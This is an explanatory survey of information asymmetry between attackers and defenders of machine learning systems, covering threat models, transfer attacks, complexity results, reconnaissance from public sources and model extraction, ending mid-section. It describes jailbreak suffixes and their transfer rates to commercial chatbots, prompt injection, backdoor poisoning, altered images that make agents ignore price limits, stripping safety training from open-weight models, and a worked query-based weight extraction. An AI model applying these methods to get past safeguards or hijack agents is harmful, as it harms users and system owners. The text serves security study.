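# Information asymmetry between attackers and defenders of machine learning systems

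## What attackers and defenders know, and what else gives attackers an advantage

Machine learning systems filter spam, flag malicious software, compare faces with identity documents and answer questions in ordinary language. In each case, someone can benefit from the system's mistakes. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such systems and of ways to resist them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's beginnings to 2004, when work on spam filters showed that a few careful changes could get a spam email past the filter while keeping it readable.

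Attackers appear to have the easier job. They can read the research papers, download the code and often the models, and test a system by using it. Defenders seldom know who will attack, how, or whether an attack has already worked. Some of the attackers' advantage comes from this difference in knowledge, but the rest has other sources and would remain even if defenders kept everything secret.

### Models, and the main ways to attack them

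A trained model is usually a mathematical function f(x; w), where x is the input (such as the pixel values of a photograph) and w is the set of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A small image classifier has thousands of parameters and a large language model has billions. A learning algorithm sets them using training data, a collection of examples of the task. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) explains that the examples for a malware detector are programs that somebody has already labeled as malicious or harmless, and that the algorithm adjusts w to reduce the difference between the function's outputs and those labels. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model computes outputs for new inputs. A query consists of sending the trained model an input and receiving an output, which may be a single label, a list of probabilities or a passage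 of text.

The most studied attack takes place after training and uses an adversarial example, which is an input designed to make the model err. In the classic demonstration, the attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the model misclassifies the picture. The changes can also be physical. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes researchers who misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the picture need not be altered at all. His example is an ordinary photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material".

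Some attacks are specific to language models. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets the model to produce output its developer forbids. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and when the model processes that material for the user, the hidden instructions cause it to act against the user's wishes. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes the weakness to the basic design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel.

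Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker slips examples into the training data or tampers with the parameters of a model that others will build on. Some attackers only want the model to perform badly, while others want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. The real cases NIST records include Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and that Microsoft withdrew after less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

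Model extraction uses a model's responses to queries to recover its parameters or build a working imitation of it. This is theft of an expensive asset, but it matters for security mostly because an attacker can study a good copy in private and use it to prepare a better attack on the original.

### What information asymmetry means

Attackers and defenders have an information asymmetry when they know different things about the system, the defence, or each other. The definition covers only knowledge, not what each side can do, when it acts, or how much it has to get right. One way to test whether an advantage comes from information is to ask whether it would disappear if each side knew everything the other knows. If it would remain, it must have some other source.

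By definition, information asymmetry can favour either side. A company knows its training data, which an outsider usually can't see, but it usually doesn't know what the outsider is after. The common phrase "the asymmetry" wrongly suggests a single quantity that always favours the attacker.

Biggio and Roli's standard description of an attacker's knowledge has four components: the training data D, the features X (the properties of an input that the model uses), the learning algorithm f, and the trained parameters w. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows only X and f, but can still collect substitute data from a similar source, perhaps have the target model label it, and train a model whose parameters approximate w. An attacker who doesn't know f either can choose another algorithm and hope that the resulting model behaves similarly.

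In what the literature calls a zero-knowledge attack, the attacker has to estimate all four. Biggio and Roli object to the name, because an attacker with no knowledge at all would not know what to change. Anyone who attacks a classifier of animal photographs knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. Someone who attacks a malware detector has to find out at least whether it analyzes a program's code or its behavior while running, because inserting code that never runs will not affect a detector that analyzes only behavior.

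*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) presented an earlier version of the scheme with a fifth component, feedback from the deployed classifier. An attacker who lacks the other components acquires them through this feedback.

### From white-box access to transfer attacks

An attacker's knowledge determines which methods he can use. With white-box access, he has the model's parameters w and can calculate, for every pixel, how making it slightly brighter or darker would change the model's error. These slopes together form the gradient. He alters the image slightly in the direction that increases the error most, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, keeping the altered image x′ close to the original x. He is looking for the x′ that maximises the loss L(w, x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where y is the correct label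 and ε is the largest change he allows.

With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The difficulty of the attack depends on what the outputs contain, so *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers who see the model's numerical scores from those who see only its final answer. Attackers who see scores can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. Attackers who see only a label have less information, but they can still trace the boundary where the label changes. For image classifiers, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries, according to NIST. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access. Many threat models (stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources) fall between black-box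 and full access, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

A transfer attack can work without any queries to the target. The attacker builds or downloads a surrogate model, attacks it with white-box methods, and sends the resulting input to the target. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, though success rates vary a good deal. An attacker who trains the surrogate on his own data depends partly on luck, as Goodfellow notes. If he can query the target, he can improve his odds with more effort by training the surrogate to imitate the target's outputs.

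An attacker without the model's parameters can usually still attack it, but needs more queries or computing time, or succeeds less reliably, than an attacker who has them.

### What each side usually knows

Defenders know much less than attackers. According to *SHERLOC* (2026), a defender almost never knows an attacker's beliefs, objective or capabilities, and reliably has only the input that arrives. The paper tries to infer the attacker's characteristics from attacks, with experiments on linear and polynomial models. This inference is limited because attackers with different aims and abilities can produce the same inputs, so a defender may learn to reproduce an attacker's behaviour without finding out what the attacker wants.

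A defender may not even know that a poisoning attack has happened. According to a result reported by NIST, a defender who makes no assumptions about the attack cannot distinguish backdoors from naturally occurring features of the data.

| | The attacker usually | The defender usually |
|---|---|---|
| Task and type of input | knows both | knows both |
| Training data | knows the kind, seldom the exact examples | has the data, but may not know of poisoned examples in it |
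| Algorithm and parameters | knows the general design; has the parameters of open-weight models, which anyone can download | knows both |
| Defence | knows the published methods, not always which one is running | knows what is running, not which untried attack would defeat it |
| Attacker's aim, skill and resources | knows them | guesses |
| Queries | sees his own, with the answers | sees everyone's, but cannot tell which are hostile |
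| Whether an attack worked | often sees it in the output | may find out late or never |

The table describes common cases, and every row has exceptions. It also doesn't show that attackers have better means of improving their position than defenders do. An attacker can learn about the target by sending it ordinary queries, but the defender has no such advantage, as Marro and Lombardi (2023) point out in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. Defenders have to make assumptions about what adversarial inputs look like, and an attacker who knows those assumptions can produce inputs that violate them.

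### Who moves last

Goodfellow thinks the problem remains unsolved mainly because defense is extremely difficult when the defender moves first. The attacker can then study the finished system and design an input for it. If the attacker has to move first, the defender can train the model on the attacks and usually wins. A white-box threat model assumes that the defender moves first, because the attacker can't have the model's parameters until the model exists.

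His example of the opposite order is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted word that a website asks visitors to type. The website's designer wants to fool a machine and has to publish the puzzles before anyone tries to solve them. Machine learning researchers could train models on the puzzles, and text CAPTCHAs have been broken since 2013. Machine learning succeeds in this case because the model can be built in response to the puzzles, whereas it fails when the model has to be fixed before the attacker acts.

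Moving last is worth little to someone who cannot see what the other side has done. If a guard can watch only one of two doors, a burglar who sees where the guard is standing takes the other door and always gets in. A burglar who arrives after the guard has chosen a door but cannot see which one gets in half the time, if the guard chose at random. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) makes a similar distinction for intruders in a computer network. The defender deploys protection, the attacker does some reconnaissance, and the attacker then knows the deployment exactly, has a probabilistic belief about it, or knows nothing about it.

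Secrecy can therefore reduce the attacker's advantage from moving last, but even a little knowledge may restore part of it. In the experiments of *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), attackers could gain from learning merely whether a model had a defence. Secrecy may also be less effective because adversarial examples transfer between models, so an input that gets past one defence may also get past the one that the defender secretly chose instead.

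In deployed systems, attackers and defenders take turns, which somewhat reduces the attackers' advantage. Biggio and Roli give the example of image spam. In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and designers turned to models that use visual features. Image spam later declined, though Biggio and colleagues consider the cause debatable, since images also took spammers more time and bandwidth. Defenders responded to each new trick only after it had reached many inboxes. A late response helps much less when one successful attack does serious harm, which is why both works urge designers to simulate attacks before release.

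### One success against every possible input

A defender has to correctly handle every input an attacker might plausibly send, because the attacker needs only one that works.

The usual way of judging a model hides this difference. Engineers measure accuracy on test data that resembles the training data, and Papernot and colleagues explain that the theory behind this procedure guarantees only a small *average* error. A model can score very well and still be wrong nearly everywhere in the regions where ordinary inputs seldom fall. Attackers have no reason to choose ordinary inputs, and they can reuse any mistake they find. If a classifier is right on 99 percent of pictures, an attacker who finds one of the others can send it repeatedly, and the classifier will be wrong every time.

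A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose an attacker may leave each number unchanged or move it up or down by one step, the smallest change that an ordinary image format can record. The picture then has 3³⁰⁷² variants, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, and no human eye could tell them apart. A defender has to rule out every one, but does not have to examine them one at a time, because mathematical methods can sometimes rule out a whole neighbourhood at once.

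Defenders also have to keep the system useful for ordinary users, and defences tend to reduce accuracy. Goodfellow gives the example of ALP, a defence tested on the ImageNet collection of photographs, which makes the model more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean pictures. He calculates that it is worth using only if about 7.1 percent or more of the inputs are adversarial. This assumes that all errors are equally bad and that nobody has a better attack than the one tested. Applying the threshold also requires defenders to know what share of their traffic is hostile, which they usually do not, so the need to handle every input and the lack of information make each other worse.

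### The harder computation

The attacker's problem may also be mathematically easier than the defender's. Marro and Lombardi studied both problems using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. They focused on ReLU networks, which combine sums and multiplications by constants with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The attacker asks whether there is an altered input, within distance ε of x, to which the network gives a different label:

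∃x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε such that f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. Here, checking means running the network on x′ and looking at the label. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves them efficiently in every case.

The defender asks whether there are valid parameters under which no such input exists:

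∃w such that, for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′; w) = f(x; w).

This problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that would be in NP if any NP question could be answered in a single step. The additional difficulty comes from the words "for all". Checking a proposed set of parameters requires showing that every nearby input keeps its label, which is already a hard problem. The result holds even if the defender wants to protect only one picture.

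The defender's problem is strictly harder only if the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and Σ₂ᴾ among its lower levels, does not collapse. This is a widely held conjecture that generalises the better-known one that P differs from NP. The result also requires inputs of fixed size and finite precision, which most image formats satisfy, and it concerns the worst case. The proofs use networks that compute logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi do not examine how likely training is to produce such networks.

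Taken at face value, the theorem makes attacking hard too, yet attackers routinely find adversarial examples. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments, on networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, a pool of seven quick attacks found adversarial examples whose distance from the original was on average only 2 to 5 percent above the true minimum. Since worst-case hardness is a poor guide to the attacker's difficulty, it may also be a poor guide to the defender's. Marro and Lombardi respond that logical puzzles of the form "there is an x such that for all y" are much harder to solve in practice than those of the form "there is an x", and that robust training has the first form. They also point to the long record of broken defences, to which Nasr and colleagues have since added 12 more, most of them with attack success rates above 90 percent. The analogy with puzzles seems reasonable, but the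 record is weaker evidence. The attackers in those studies also moved last, so either that advantage or the easier computational problem could explain their success.

The theorem applies to defences that work by training. A defence that acts when an input arrives can reverse the asymmetry, as Marro and Lombardi show by constructing one called Counter-Attack. For each input, the defender searches for a differently labelled input within distance ε, just as an attacker would, and flags the original input if the search succeeds. If an attacker has moved x to an x′ within ε that has a different label, then x is a differently labelled neighbour of x′, so the defender finds it and flags x′. To escape, the attacker has to go further than ε and find an input that has the wrong label and whose neighbours within ε all share that label. Because this condition covers all the neighbours, the attacker's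 problem is now the Σ₂ᴾ-complete one.

Counter-Attack's full guarantee needs an exact search, which takes a lot of computation. Experiments with exact search took about 45,000 processor-core hours for some 2,300 pictures from each of two collections, on small networks in nine configurations per collection. The system must then either refuse flagged inputs or send them to a slower and more reliable judge, such as a person. With a fragile model, it would flag nearly every input. Marro and Lombardi present Counter-Attack as a proof of concept, which is the right description given these figures.

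The computational advantage also does not extend to every kind of attack. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning cannot hide the trigger so well that no defender with realistic computing power could reconstruct it. The model had to learn the trigger from a manageable number of samples, and a defender with as many samples, labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, can learn it too by rerunning the attacker's procedure. This condition is demanding, because a defender who has no idea which inputs set off the backdoor has no such samples and therefore lacks information rather than computing power.

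### A classifier without secrets

Suppose a company runs an image classifier, and both sides reveal all their secrets. The company publishes its training data, features, algorithm, parameters and defence. The attackers reveal who they are, which picture they want the system to misread, what methods they know and how much computing power they can use. The exact input they will send is still unknown, because they have not chosen it yet.

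The attackers no longer need queries, surrogate models or luck. The company no longer has to guess at a threat model. It can test its classifier against the methods the attackers will use, decide whether a defence is worth the loss of accuracy, remove poisoned examples and close the attackers' accounts.

The company also loses some potentially large advantages that depended on the attackers' ignorance. *Whetstones* (2026) studies malware that adapts to a detector by trial and error. The defender trains offline on hundreds of thousands of recorded events, while each malware variant gives the attacker one bit of information, survival or detection, from a ten-minute live trial that risks exposure. *Whetstones* estimates that the defender has 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data. The defender can also feed the attacker false results from decoy machines and make what the attacker has learned obsolete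 by releasing a new detector. *Whetstones* calls the data gap structural, but it lasts only as long as the attacker must experiment on the live system. An attacker with a private copy of the detector could run as many trials as he liked, and decoys could not mislead him.

The order of moves survives full disclosure, and its value can even be written down. Let L(w, x′) be the company's loss when it has chosen parameters w and the attackers have chosen input x′. For every such loss,

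max over x′ of [min over w of L(w, x′)] ≤ min over w of [max over x′ of L(w, x′)].

On the left side of the formula, the attackers commit first and the company adjusts its model to their input. The loss there is close to zero, since any competent model can learn the right label for one known picture. On the right side, the company commits first, as it does in reality. Both sides know everything in both cases, so the difference between the two losses is due only to who moves last. In the formula, the attackers gain exactly what the company loses. Goodfellow points out that this is often untrue, for instance when an intruder needs a face recognition system to mistake him for one particular employee. The numbers change in such cases, but the attackers still move last.

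Defenders also still have to cover every input after the parameters are published, because publication does not reduce the number of pictures close to a given picture. Attackers still need only one of those pictures that fools the network. The computational gap remains too, because the theorems of Marro and Lombardi already assume that both sides have a complete description of the network. In those theorems, robust training is hard because it requires a search for good parameters, and further disclosure would not shorten that search.

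The designers of a good cipher can publish everything except the key and still prove it secure under stated conditions. NIST notes that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most mitigations are used because they appear to work.

If the company now hides its secrets again, the attackers must go back to queries and surrogates, and moving last helps them somewhat less because they see less of the defense they are responding to. For some systems, this may be a substantial gain for the company. But the classifier still errs on the same inputs, and robust training is no easier. The company also goes back to not knowing who is attacking, what they want, or whether they have already succeeded, since hiding the parameters doesn't reveal any of this.

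## What an attacker can learn from public sources

Attackers can know a great deal about a company's model even when its parameters are secret. Much of what they need is in research papers, public datasets, free software and the company's own documentation. They can collect most of it without querying the model, so the company usually can't tell that anybody is preparing an attack.

### What is public, and what it gives away

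MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, regularly updates *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. In the July 2026 version, the first stages of an attack are reconnaissance, in which attackers gather information about a target, and resource development, in which they acquire data, models and tools.

| Public source | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| Research papers and preprints | The design of a company's models, sometimes in enough detail to rebuild them, and the known weaknesses of that kind of model |
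| Technical reports, blogs, talks and patents | How the company uses its models in practice, and which software they run on |
| Attack and testing tools | Working code |
| Public datasets | Examples similar to the target's training data |
| Open-weight models | A ready-made surrogate, or even the model from which the company made its product |
| Websites, documentation and apps | Whether a product uses machine learning, which documents an assistant reads, and sometimes the model file itself |
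| Job adverts | Hints about the company's software and plans |

MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks lists hiring among the business matters that public websites reveal (MITRE, 2020). A job advert for engineers who know a particular model suggests that the company uses it. One advert reveals little, but attackers can combine it with other public information, and MITRE notes that they may use AI services to collect and analyse such information at scale.

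NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Many researchers also publish their code so that others can reproduce their results. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* names three research libraries that attackers could use: CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, shows how little work an attack can take when an expert has an exact copy of the model. In one afternoon, Lohn produced many versions of an attack on a common image classifier. The classifier had originally labeled a photograph of a university building as a castle. After changes that a person would hardly notice, it labeled the building as a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. Each version took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

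Configuration files for AI agents are a newer source. An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. A publicly accessible configuration file can contain the agent's standing instructions, its tools, and sometimes passwords. MITRE added these files to its catalogue in April 2026.

MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for it, from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents. Collecting public models, data and configurations is graded "realized". Searching research publications and the victim's own websites is only "demonstrated", mostly by researchers and by red teams, who attack systems to test them. This grade may understate what criminals do, since reading a paper leaves no trace. If a company hosts its own datasets or models, however, its records may show who downloaded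 them.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a typical gray-box attack, which lies between white-box and black-box, the attacker knows which features the model uses and has data with the same distribution as the training data. Public sources can often give an outsider both. In Biggio and Roli's notation, the outsider then knows the feature set X, has a good idea of the learning algorithm f and has a substitute for the training data D, but still lacks the parameters w.

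### From public material to a working attack

An attacker who doesn't have the target model's parameters can use a similar model, called a surrogate, instead. He can learn from public sources what the target does, what kind of input it takes and sometimes what architecture it has, then download a similar model or train one on similar data. In a transfer attack, he crafts an adversarial example against one or more surrogates and sends it to the target. According to MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, this should work if the surrogates are close enough to the target. Until he sends the example, he can work entirely on his own computer, where the defender cannot interfere.

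Researchers have sometimes rebuilt a model from public sources. MITRE records one case involving GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full. Researchers read its public description, reconstructed its training data by hand, adapted the code of a similar public model called Grover, and trained a model that performed about as well as the original on most test datasets.

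More often, attackers combine public material with answers from the target. In another of MITRE's cases, researchers learned from published papers which datasets and architectures commercial translation services used, and gathered similar ones. They then had the services translate sentences and trained their own models on the results. Inputs they designed against these replicas made the real services change words, drop sentences and produce vulgar output.

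Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker can start with few pictures. For a classifier of handwritten digits, he needs about ten of each digit, and they don't have to come from the target's training data. The target labels the pictures, and the attacker trains a surrogate on them. He then makes new pictures by shifting each old one in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, has the target label those as well, and trains again. The labels on the new pictures help locate where the target's answers change. Training on pictures of random noise didn't produce a useful surrogate, while the number and size of the surrogate's layers made little difference.

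The researchers tried this on classifiers hosted by three companies. MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84 percent of the resulting adversarial examples, Amazon's 96 percent and Google's 89 percent. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow needed only 800 queries to reach the Amazon and Google figures in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). These experiments showed that the method works, but the targets were fairly easy. The companies' services had trained the models for the researchers' own accounts, so none was a product in use with other safeguards around it. Any wrong label also counted as a success.

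### Why an attack on one model works on another

Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's error with respect to the input, and g_t the gradient of the target's error. The attacker can calculate only g_s. If he moves the input a small distance ε in that direction, the target's error grows by approximately

ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access he would follow g_t itself, and cos θ would be 1. If cos θ is 0.25, the transferred change has a quarter of the effect, or the attacker has to make a change four times as large.

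This formula helps explain a finding by Demontis and colleagues, reported by NIST, that transfer depends on the target's own vulnerability, which corresponds to ‖g_t‖, and on the surrogate's complexity. A very complex surrogate has many irregularities of its own, so its gradient may lead to a mistake that no other model makes.

For small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude. Yet Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the target's. Something must make the models similar, and there are three main possible causes.

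Models that learn the same task tend to rely on the same features, because those features are useful whatever the architecture. NIST cites experiments in which a single pattern could be added to most pictures to mislead networks of several designs. Papernot and colleagues also transferred attacks between quite different kinds of model, such as decision trees and support vector machines.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues appended a string of apparently meaningless text to requests that a chatbot should refuse. They used the gradients of open-weight models to replace parts of the string until the models began to comply. Suffixes optimised for many requests and several models also worked on commercial chatbots. *TAO-Attack* (2026) follows the same design with a better search method. A suffix built on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, succeeded on 82 percent of test requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but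 success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations between users and ChatGPT, so it had learned partly from OpenAI's models. That could be why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable, although it was also an older model with weaker safeguards.

The third possible explanation is that the models share a pretrained part. Many models that accept pictures contain an image encoder, which converts a picture into numbers that the language model can use. Common choices are CLIP, whose parameters OpenAI published, and its relatives. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) uses altered images to make AI agents ignore a price limit. The attack succeeded 82 percent of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52 percent on a close relative, and 45 and 39 percent on two encoders of other types. This test, which the paper calls preliminary, suggests that shared parts matter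 a good deal, but they can't be the whole explanation because the attack still succeeded 39 percent of the time on an unrelated encoder.

Attackers can rely less on any one surrogate by using several. In the same paper, attacks built on one of two models worked on GPT-4o 13 or 16 percent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks built on both worked 41 percent of the time, presumably because a change that works on both is less likely to exploit a quirk of either. Adding two more models raised the rate only to 45 percent. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports a similar gain for text, with success on GPT-4 rising from 12 to 22 percent when the researchers added surrogates that divide text into different units.

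Transfer also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular mistake. Lohn's altered photograph had a good chance of causing other classifiers to make a mistake, but it was much less likely to make them label it a "triceratops". Lohn writes that an attacker who needs a particular mistake generally needs to know more about the target.

### How well attacks transfer to commercial models

Text attacks transfer rather poorly to recent commercial models. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) took prompts that had succeeded on open-weight models and tested them on five commercial ones. The prompts worked least well on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. There, the best combination of open-weight model and attack method succeeded 34 percent of the time. The attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) succeeded 47 percent of the time on GPT-4.1 but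 only 19 percent on GPT-5, and every earlier attack in the paper's comparison failed completely on GPT-5.

The paper mainly credits separate filters with blocking suffix attacks on commercial models. These filters check a model's answer for harmful content before the user sees it, and an attacker who practises on a bare open-weight model never encounters them. This explanation is plausible, but filters can't be the only obstacle, because suffixes also transfer unevenly between open-weight models. In *SALSA* (2026), the 2023 method succeeded on only 22 percent of attempts against Llama 2, 21 percent against Vicuna and 43 percent against Mistral.

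Attacks can also transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed successful attacks among several open-weight models and found that the largest was much less vulnerable to attacks developed on the others. The paper recommends using larger open-weight models as surrogates. If that is right, every strong new open-weight model also gives attackers a better surrogate for commercial systems.

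Altered images do better. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a typical test with 1,000 pairs of pictures. The researchers change the first picture of each pair by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps, so that three public CLIP models represent it much like the second. A commercial model then describes the altered picture and the second one. GPT-4o scores how similar the descriptions are, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69 percent on Claude 4.6 and 77 percent on Claude 4.7.

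Such figures depend heavily on the threshold, because two descriptions can be fairly similar even when the model has not mistaken one picture for the other. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) compares two attacks built on the same three CLIP models, and both success rates fall as the criterion becomes stricter. The rates are therefore not directly comparable with those for jailbreaks, where a judge decides whether the model produced forbidden content. Images may still be easier to attack than text, because pixels can be changed by tiny amounts and words can't, many models have similar encoders, and a wrong description of a harmless picture contains nothing that a content filter would block.

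Newer models are sometimes more resistant to existing attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered pictures and their captions together and asked small OpenAI models whether the two matched. An existing attack method succeeded about 69 percent of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but 33 percent on GPT-5 Nano and 47 percent on GPT-5 Mini. Newer models can also be more vulnerable. *PHANTOM* (2026) is a collection of ready-made jailbreaks for models that read both pictures and text. In one set of its results, success rates ranged from under 1 to 17 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 21 to 61 percent for its successor, Opus 4.7. A company that updates its model can't assume that old attacks have stopped working.

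### Products built on open-weight models

Many companies build a product by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, private dataset. If the public parameters are w₀ and fine-tuning changes them by Δ, then the product's parameters are w₀ + Δ, and an attacker knows everything except Δ. When Δ is small, the gradients of the two models tend to point in nearly the same direction, which gives the attacker nearly white-box access. Lohn compares having an exact copy of a model to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against similar drones. The base model is not an exact copy of the fine-tuned product, but it may be close enough to use in the same way.

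MITRE describes an exercise in which a red team identified the public base model behind a target system and downloaded it. The team then built a program that kept altering an image and checking the public model's response, until the model misclassified the image while a person could see no difference. The target also misclassified the altered image. Because the team ran these queries on its own copy of the public model, the target's owner couldn't see them.

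*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) reports a larger measurement, on models that search for computer code. Its attack alters a piece of code so that the model rates it a better match for a user's query, which could lead programmers to copy code with security flaws. The researchers built attacks on two public models, tested them on 20,000 pairs of queries and code, and tried them on other models, including fine-tuned and commercial ones. The rated similarity rose in over 95 percent of cases. This result is limited because a higher rating does not always bring the code to the top of the list. Published measurements for chatbots made from open-weight models are hard to find, so it remains unclear how much ordinary fine-tuning protects them.

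The attacker first has to find out which base model the company used. The company may name it on its blog, and some products contain the model itself. In another of MITRE's cases, researchers searched the Google Play store for apps with built-in models and extracted the model files, which gave them full access to the models in compiled form.

For some purposes, the attacker can ignore the product. Someone who wants a language model to produce forbidden text can download the base model and remove its safety training, or use one of the "uncensored" versions that people share in public collections. The company's filters can't prevent this, though they still matter against an attacker who targets the product's users or the private documents it can read.

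### What public sources leave out

The image results show that public surrogate models can be enough to make a commercial model misread a picture. But those tests accessed the model through its API, and a product usually contains more than the model.

In another case from MITRE's catalogue, researchers attacking Cylance's malware detector began with the company's public talks and patents, which outlined how the detector worked. They learned only after obtaining the product and turning on detailed logging that a second model could override the first and pass any file it trusted. They then added features of trusted files to malware, and it got through. Likewise, Kaspersky's website disclosed that its antivirus software used machine learning, but researchers had to take the installed program apart to find out which features it collected. In a third exercise, a red team searched public sources,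 then used a valid account to copy the model and its training data from inside the company's network.

Public sources often omit the exact defence too, which affects an attacker's choice of surrogate. The work on transparency and security mentioned earlier tested attacks across 181 models and found that even a little knowledge of the defence can help an attacker.

An attacker who has studied only the model also can't know how the rest of the system will respond. Lohn gives the example of a sticker that makes a car's vision model read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The car may still stop, because its radar detects crossing traffic or because it has a rule against crossing blind intersections at speed. The attacker may therefore have a perfect adversarial example for the vision model and still fail to cause an accident.

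Attackers also seldom know what the company monitors. A surrogate reduces the number of inputs they have to send, but they usually need more than one. If each attempt had an independent 19 percent chance of success, the rate for the best attack on GPT-5, ten attempts would give an attacker about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because 19 percent is the share of test requests that succeeded, and some requests may fail however often the attacker repeats them. Each attempt gives the company another chance to notice the attacker and close the account, and the company is unlikely to publish how many failures it will tolerate.

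## What an attacker can learn by querying a system

A product's exact parameters are seldom public, but its answers depend on them. Anyone who can send inputs can therefore attempt model extraction, which means using the answers to build a copy of the model. An attacker can also use the answers to improve an attack step by step. Both methods work better when each answer contains more information and when the attacker can make more attempts.

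### Four queries to a small model

Suppose a spam filter looks at three features of a message and returns the probability that the message is spam. It uses a logistic model,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)),

where each weight w determines how much a feature counts and the bias b is a constant. An attacker knows the formula but none of these four numbers. He can convert each probability into log-odds:

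ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b.

The right side is linear in the input, so each answer gives the attacker one linear equation. There are four unknowns, so four well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.881 | 2 | w₃ = 2 |

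The attacker now has white-box access. He can score any message on his own computer, and he knows that increasing the second feature makes a message look harmless.

If the filter returned only "spam" or "not spam", he would learn little more than the signs of the weights from these queries. To compare w₁ with w₃, he could set x₁ to −1 and look for the value of x₃ at which the label changes. With a bias of zero, this happens at 0.5, so w₃ must be twice w₁. He could locate the point to within a thousandth with about ten queries, each halving the remaining range. He could never learn the overall scale of the weights, because doubling all of them changes no label, but he doesn't need the scale to get past the filter.

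The same method works for a logistic model with any number of features d and takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried it on Amazon's machine learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying one model took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, this would have cost about 74 cents.

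Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, have no equation to solve, but the confidence value that BigML's service returned usually differed from one path through the tree to another. Tramèr and colleagues used these values to tell the paths apart and reconstructed two trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. With only labels, they still copied several kinds of model with over 99 percent agreement, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

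### One layer of a language model

Large language models have billions of parameters and no such simple formula, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two models that OpenAI was selling (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

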